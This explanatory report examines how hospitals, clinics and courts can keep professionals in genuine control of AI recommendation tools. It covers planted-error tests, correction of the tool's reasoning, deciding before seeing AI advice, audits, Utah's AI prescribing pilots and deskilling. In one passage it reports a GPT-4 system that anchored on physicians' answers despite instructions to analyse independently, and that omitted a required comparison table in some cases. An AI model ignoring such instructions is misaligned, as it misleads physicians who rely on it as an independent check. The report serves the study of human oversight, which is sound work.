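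A test with planted errors can overstate how many errors doctors catch in everyday practice, because doctors look harder when they know they are being tested and when a third of the recommendations are wrong rather than one in fifty. The measured catch rate is therefore best read as an upper limit. Small tests are also imprecise. If doctors catch 8 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 64%.

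Green wants agencies to test how people and an algorithm work together before adopting a tool, first in experiments with lay people, which are quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who will use it. Experiments with lay people can reveal a confusing display, but they cannot show whether a doctor will remember something about a patient of ten years. Green also wants agencies to keep monitoring how people respond to the tool after adoption. None of the policies Green examined required any test of people and algorithm together before use.

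### Correcting the tool's reasoning

The idea of tracking suggests another test, for tools that let the professional correct the displayed reasoning. Suppose the anticoagulant tool displays the step "the patient takes tablets reliably", and the doctor changes it to "the patient often misses doses". If the tool responds to the relevant reasons, it should now recommend a different drug or at least warn that missed doses make the original one risky.

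A tester would repeat this with many cases and decide in advance what each correction should change. Some corrections, such as fixing a misspelt name, should make no difference. The tester would also enter some that are deliberately false. If the tester writes that the kidneys are failing when the latest blood test is normal, a good tool would point out the conflict. A tool that accepts whatever the doctor types only repeats the doctor's opinion, so it can't help when the doctor is mistaken.

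The tester should also rerun each case without the correction to see how often the recommendation changes anyway. In Bhowal and Mahanta's tests, the models' answers often did not follow altered reasoning. A doctor therefore cannot assume that a correction will affect the recommendation, even when the software sends it back to the model.

Some software may not send the doctor's edits back to the model that made the recommendation. If the screen shows only a summary that a separate model wrote, nothing later in the process uses that text. The doctor can edit it, but the recommendation stays the same and the pharmacy still receives an order for the original drug.

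An edit box that has no effect on the recommendation can be worse than none. A doctor who types in that the patient has missed tablets may reasonably believe that the tool has factored this in, and sign. The record will then show a true statement about the patient next to a recommendation generated without it, and an auditor may conclude that the tool factored in the missed tablets and still recommended the drug.

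The doctor can still prescribe something else, but the prescription form allows that with or without the edit box. A hospital can find out what the box does by correcting an important step in a test case, then checking whether the software produces a new recommendation and which drug appears on the order.

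## Which working arrangements give professionals real control?

Some remedies change what the professional sees and does on the screen, and others change how the hospital, firm or court organises the work. Researchers have mostly tested changes to the screen, usually with written cases. Few of their trials counted how many wrong recommendations people rejected, so a remedy can do well in a trial without giving professionals more control.

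### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The simplest change is to have the doctor record a decision before the software shows its recommendation. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A doctor who has already written "misses tablets, avoid short-acting drugs" can weigh that note against the passage about kidney function. The hospital also gets a record of which recommendations changed the doctor's mind.

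Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters when physicians see an AI's analysis. Seventy US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to act as a colleague. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, using ordinary reference sources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. Graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

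In this trial, deciding before seeing the AI's analysis did not lead to better decisions and may have led to slightly worse ones. Physicians who saw the analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The three-point difference between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher when only the final diagnosis and next steps were counted.

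This doesn't settle which order gives physicians more control. The AI alone averaged 87%, so on these cases anything that moved physicians towards its answers would tend to raise their scores. The study did not include deliberately wrong advice to test who would reject it. Among physicians who answered first, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's analysis.

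The AI in the trial also anchored on the physician's answer, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse each case independently first. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, compared with 3% when it had not. Such agreement can falsely reassure the physician, because the AI's answer is not an independent second opinion. Developers could avoid this by storing the physician's answer and sending it to the model only after the model has produced its own.

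Physicians who answered first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half excluding those who did not follow the instructions. The bigger drawback is that the professional has to do the whole task, so the tool saves little time. A hospital might reserve this arrangement for decisions where a mistake would be serious.

### Prompts that make people stop and think

Software can also discourage people from quickly agreeing with AI advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 online participants a nutrition task with AI advice. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to see it. Participants relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when the advice and an explanation appeared immediately, but they still sometimes followed it. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced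 this reliance.

In a more recent experiment, *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested reminders about responsibility. They asked 96 physicians to diagnose ten written cases, then showed them advice and reasons from GPT-5.2. All the physicians committed to a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so the experiment tested what the reminders added to committing first.

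| What physicians were told about responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.2% | 15 points |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% | 19 points |
| The physician and the AI's developers share responsibility equally | 49.6% | 38 points |
| Responsibility depends on the situation, with cues when the physician and AI disagree | 71.7% | 4 points |

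Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference. Sharing responsibility equally made their confidence a much worse guide to their accuracy. The cues at points of disagreement improved both their accuracy and how well their confidence matched it. With only 24 physicians in each group, the true gain in accuracy from the cues could be as small as about 4 points or as large as about 21. Overall accuracy also does not show whether the cues helped physicians reject bad advice or accept good advice.

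If the physician's diagnosis matched the AI's, the software moved on to the next case. A prompt triggered by disagreement therefore cannot help when both make the same mistake. Prompting after every decision would not solve this for long, because people learn to click through the prompts. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

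### Evidence that is quick to check

Explanations seem to help people catch errors mainly when checking them takes little effort. The anticoagulant tool could show the kidney result and its date next to the sentence in the dosing guideline that applies to it. The software should copy that sentence directly from the guideline, since a language model might misquote it. Below it, the screen could list the most important assumptions and what the record contains about each. An entry such as "Takes every tablet: no information" would let the doctor see and correct an omission that would otherwise be hidden.

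Displaying the assumptions that matter for each drug addresses a lack of knowledge, and it might also expose citations that are on the right subject but don't support the answer. The doctor spends only a few seconds on the display. The developer has more work, because somebody has to choose the assumptions in advance, and the list will omit any that nobody thought of. There is still little direct evidence that such displays help clinicians reject wrong advice.

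A tool could go further and make no recommendation, an approach the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023 as "evaluative AI". The professional chooses an option to consider, and the software presents the evidence for and against it, so there is no recommendation to approve without thinking. In a 2024 experiment by Le, Miller and colleagues, lay participants made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI with this support than with a recommendation, but they also used the AI slightly less when it was right.

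Everett and colleagues' system combined the two approaches by giving recommendations, then generating a table that showed who had suggested each diagnosis and what supported or contradicted it. According to the study's 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, the AI failed to display this comparison in 10% of the cases where the physician had answered first, so a hospital should not rely on a model to follow written instructions when an important safeguard depends on it.

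Several options also take more effort to interpret, and the sepsis experiment showed no benefit from presenting them. This approach probably suits a lawyer preparing an argument or a judge with a day to decide better than a doctor who has four minutes to decide.

### Concepts the user can correct

Some models are designed so that a professional's correction always feeds into the output. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues described the best-known design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). To grade arthritis from knee X-rays, one of their models first estimated clinical features that radiologists recognise, such as bone spurs and joint narrowing, then calculated the grade from those estimates alone. If the model wrongly detects bone spurs, a radiologist can correct that entry and the software recalculates the grade.

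An anticoagulant tool built this way might show "kidney function: normal", "bleeding risk: low" and "takes tablets reliably: yes". If the doctor changed the last entry, the tool would recalculate its recommendation. The doctor could therefore change the recommendation as well as the prescription, which an edit box not connected to the model would not allow.

The design has known weaknesses. The doctor can correct only the concepts that the developer included, so if the tool has no entry for missed tablets, the doctor still cannot correct its output for them. Developers also need experts to label every concept in the training data, which is expensive, and a short list of concepts may leave out information that would make the output more accurate.

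A subtler problem is leakage, which Mahinpei and colleagues examined in 2021. Models often store a concept as a score, such as 0.83, instead of a plain yes or no. During training, the exact score can come to encode other information that helps predict the answer, such as the patient's age. The label on the screen then describes only part of what the score encodes. If a doctor changes 0.83 to 1, the hidden information is lost, and the output may change for reasons unrelated to the correction.

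Koh and colleagues found that corrections improved the model's predictions, but they simulated an expert who always entered the right value, whereas real doctors sometimes enter wrong ones. This design is also hard to apply to language models, whose answers can depend on much more than the steps they display.

### Time for the cases that need it

Doctors cannot use an explanation they have no time to read, so a clinic can work out how long a proper check takes and schedule only as many cases as its doctors have time to check. Suppose they receive 40 recommendations a day and a full check takes ten minutes. Checking them all would take six hours and 40 minutes, which is more time than most clinics have. If the clinic fully checks eight difficult cases and gives the other 32 two minutes each, the work takes two hours and 24 minutes.

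This also seems to suit the people doing the checking. Faas and colleagues found that workshop participants who disliked checking every answer preferred to focus on borderline cases or on mistakes they had learned to expect from the AI.

The best evidence for distributing attention this way comes from breast screening. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants, software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read most of the scans and two read those with the highest scores, whereas standard screening uses two readers for every scan. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that reading workload fell by 44% and cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common. The software also marked suspicious areas on the scans, so the improvement may not have come from how the programme allocated readers.

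Referral needs a good way to identify the difficult cases. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite research in which medical software became more reliable when it could withhold uncertain answers. But a model's uncertainty reflects only the information it has. The anticoagulant tool could be very confident about the patient who skips tablets, because everything in the record supports the new drug. A clinic should therefore also refer cases by rule, for example whenever nobody has confirmed that the patient takes tablets regularly.

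### Audits, planted errors and freedom to refuse

Hospitals that review only overrides miss the wrong recommendations that doctors accept. At Clinic A in the earlier example, doctors overrode 50 of 1,000 recommendations and accepted 60 that were wrong. An audit of the 50 overrides would find none of those 60, while a random sample of 100 accepted recommendations would include about six.

The specialist who audits each case should decide what to do before seeing the recommendation or the doctor's decision, or the audit may repeat the same bias. At ten minutes per case, a sample of 100 would take about 17 hours. Gaube and colleagues would separate auditing from the real-time checking of individual outputs, and give it to people who look for patterns and can have the system retrained or redesigned. A doctor who sees one patient at a time is unlikely to notice that the tool generally handles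 missed tablets badly.

Planting errors helps measure the catch rate and might also keep people alert. In a 2005 laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for an object missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, but 30% of the time when only 1% did. As AI tools improve, their mistakes become rare enough that doctors could start missing a larger share of them. Planting a few more could counteract this, although the evidence comes from visual searches and may not apply to prescriptions. Checking planted errors also takes up doctors' time, and they will resent it if managers use the results to punish people.

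Doctors also need to be able to override the tool's advice without being punished. A hospital can remove any penalties for overriding and ask for a one-line reason after the decision instead of a supervisor's approval before it. The protection has to cover reasonable overrides that turn out badly, because punishing one doctor could lead a whole department to follow the tool. Some careless overrides will go unpunished as a result, though a good audit should still find them. The hospital cannot promise how a court would judge an override.

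### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is experimenting with review that becomes lighter as evidence accumulates. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced a state-approved pilot in which AI prescribes acne treatment after a questionnaire and a face scan. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
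2. For up to 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the software has escalated.

From the second stage, the pilot goes beyond decision support because no professional makes the decision. It is still a useful example, since a hospital could loosen its checks on a recommendation tool in the same way. To move to the next stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

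These conditions are better than a fixed date, but they are weaker than they look. If the physicians see the AI's prescription before forming their own view, 95% agreement may partly reflect automation bias, which the company could avoid by having them prescribe first. Even if none of the 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could be almost 3%. In the last stage, if 10 of 1,000 prescriptions in a month were wrong, a 10% sample would miss all of them about a third of the time. These risks are reasonable to accept for acne treatment but would not be for an anticoagulant.

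Utah had already allowed another company, Doctronic, to use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians were to check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that results from the first five months suggested the software's decisions generally matched physicians' decisions, but the sample was small and the reviewers were the company's own doctors. The state has begun an independent review.

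Health law professor Michelle Mello, quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, warns that approving one limited use can quickly lead to a much larger role for AI than anyone first intended. A staged scheme therefore also needs a rule for tightening review again, such as when the developer replaces the model.

### Do professionals lose the skill to check?

All these arrangements depend on professionals who can still do the work themselves. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported worrying evidence from Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Across 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, the share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards.

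The study was observational, comparing two periods without randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI. The patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the periods. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the period and 27.2% after it. Less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but their rate afterwards was not significantly different from before.

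The trial also lacked random assignment, since every doctor went through the phases in the same order. It included only six experienced doctors, and its results are compatible with a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. It therefore makes a large general loss of skill less likely but doesn't rule it out. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that beginners who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained without it, but it also included only six doctors.

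Regular work without AI is the obvious precaution against losing skill. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually when conditions allowed, for much the same reason. In medicine, patients examined on a practice day might lose the benefit of AI. One randomised trial that Sánchez reviews found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Hospitals can avoid this problem by using simulated cases or by asking doctors to decide before they see the AI's answer. They should still measure unassisted performance regularly, because accuracy with the tool can hide a decline in doctors' own skill.

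### When the AI does better alone

A professional's review can make an AI's result worse. In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Everett and colleagues used a better-designed system that narrowed the gap between assisted physicians and the AI, but the physicians still did no better than the AI alone.

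Emanuel and colleagues argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI alone will probably soon outperform physicians who use AI at several tasks, including diagnosis and prescribing. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises their argument, which relies partly on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. In those experiments, working together improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. Two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. Nearly all their evidence also comes from written or simulated cases, and a written case is easier for the AI when someone has already collected the relevant facts, such as that the patient skips tablets.

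Still, the argument has a sound mathematical basis. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. Review prevents *e* × *c* errors per case and adds (1 − *e*) × *f*, under the same assumptions as in the comparison of Clinics A and B. It reduces errors only if

*c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

The more accurate the tool is, the harder it is for human review to improve results. The last column shows the largest share of correct recommendations that doctors could override before their review did more harm than good, if they catch 40% of the wrong ones.

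| Wrong recommendations | Required ratio of catch rate to false override rate | Highest acceptable false override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |

Review may still be worth keeping above these limits if the errors that doctors catch are much more serious than the ones they add.

There are reasons to keep a professional involved even when the AI is better at its task, and they call for different kinds of involvement. If the doctor's advantage is knowing about the missed tablets, it is best to ask the patient about them and enter the answer before the tool runs. If the choice involves a trade-off, such as convenience against the risk of bleeding, the patient needs someone to discuss it with. If the concern is that the tool might fail or encounter patients unlike those in its tests, the hospital needs auditors who will notice the problem and people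 who can take over.

In court, a defendant is entitled to a decision from a judge who has heard the arguments and can answer for the sentence, even if a model predicts reoffending more accurately.

None of these reasons justifies having a doctor approve every recommendation after a brief look if tests show that this adds serious errors. The law may still require the approval, as it does for some uses in Texas and California. In that case the clinic should keep the approval step, stop counting it as a safety check, and devote as much of the doctor's time as possible to talking to patients and auditing the tool.
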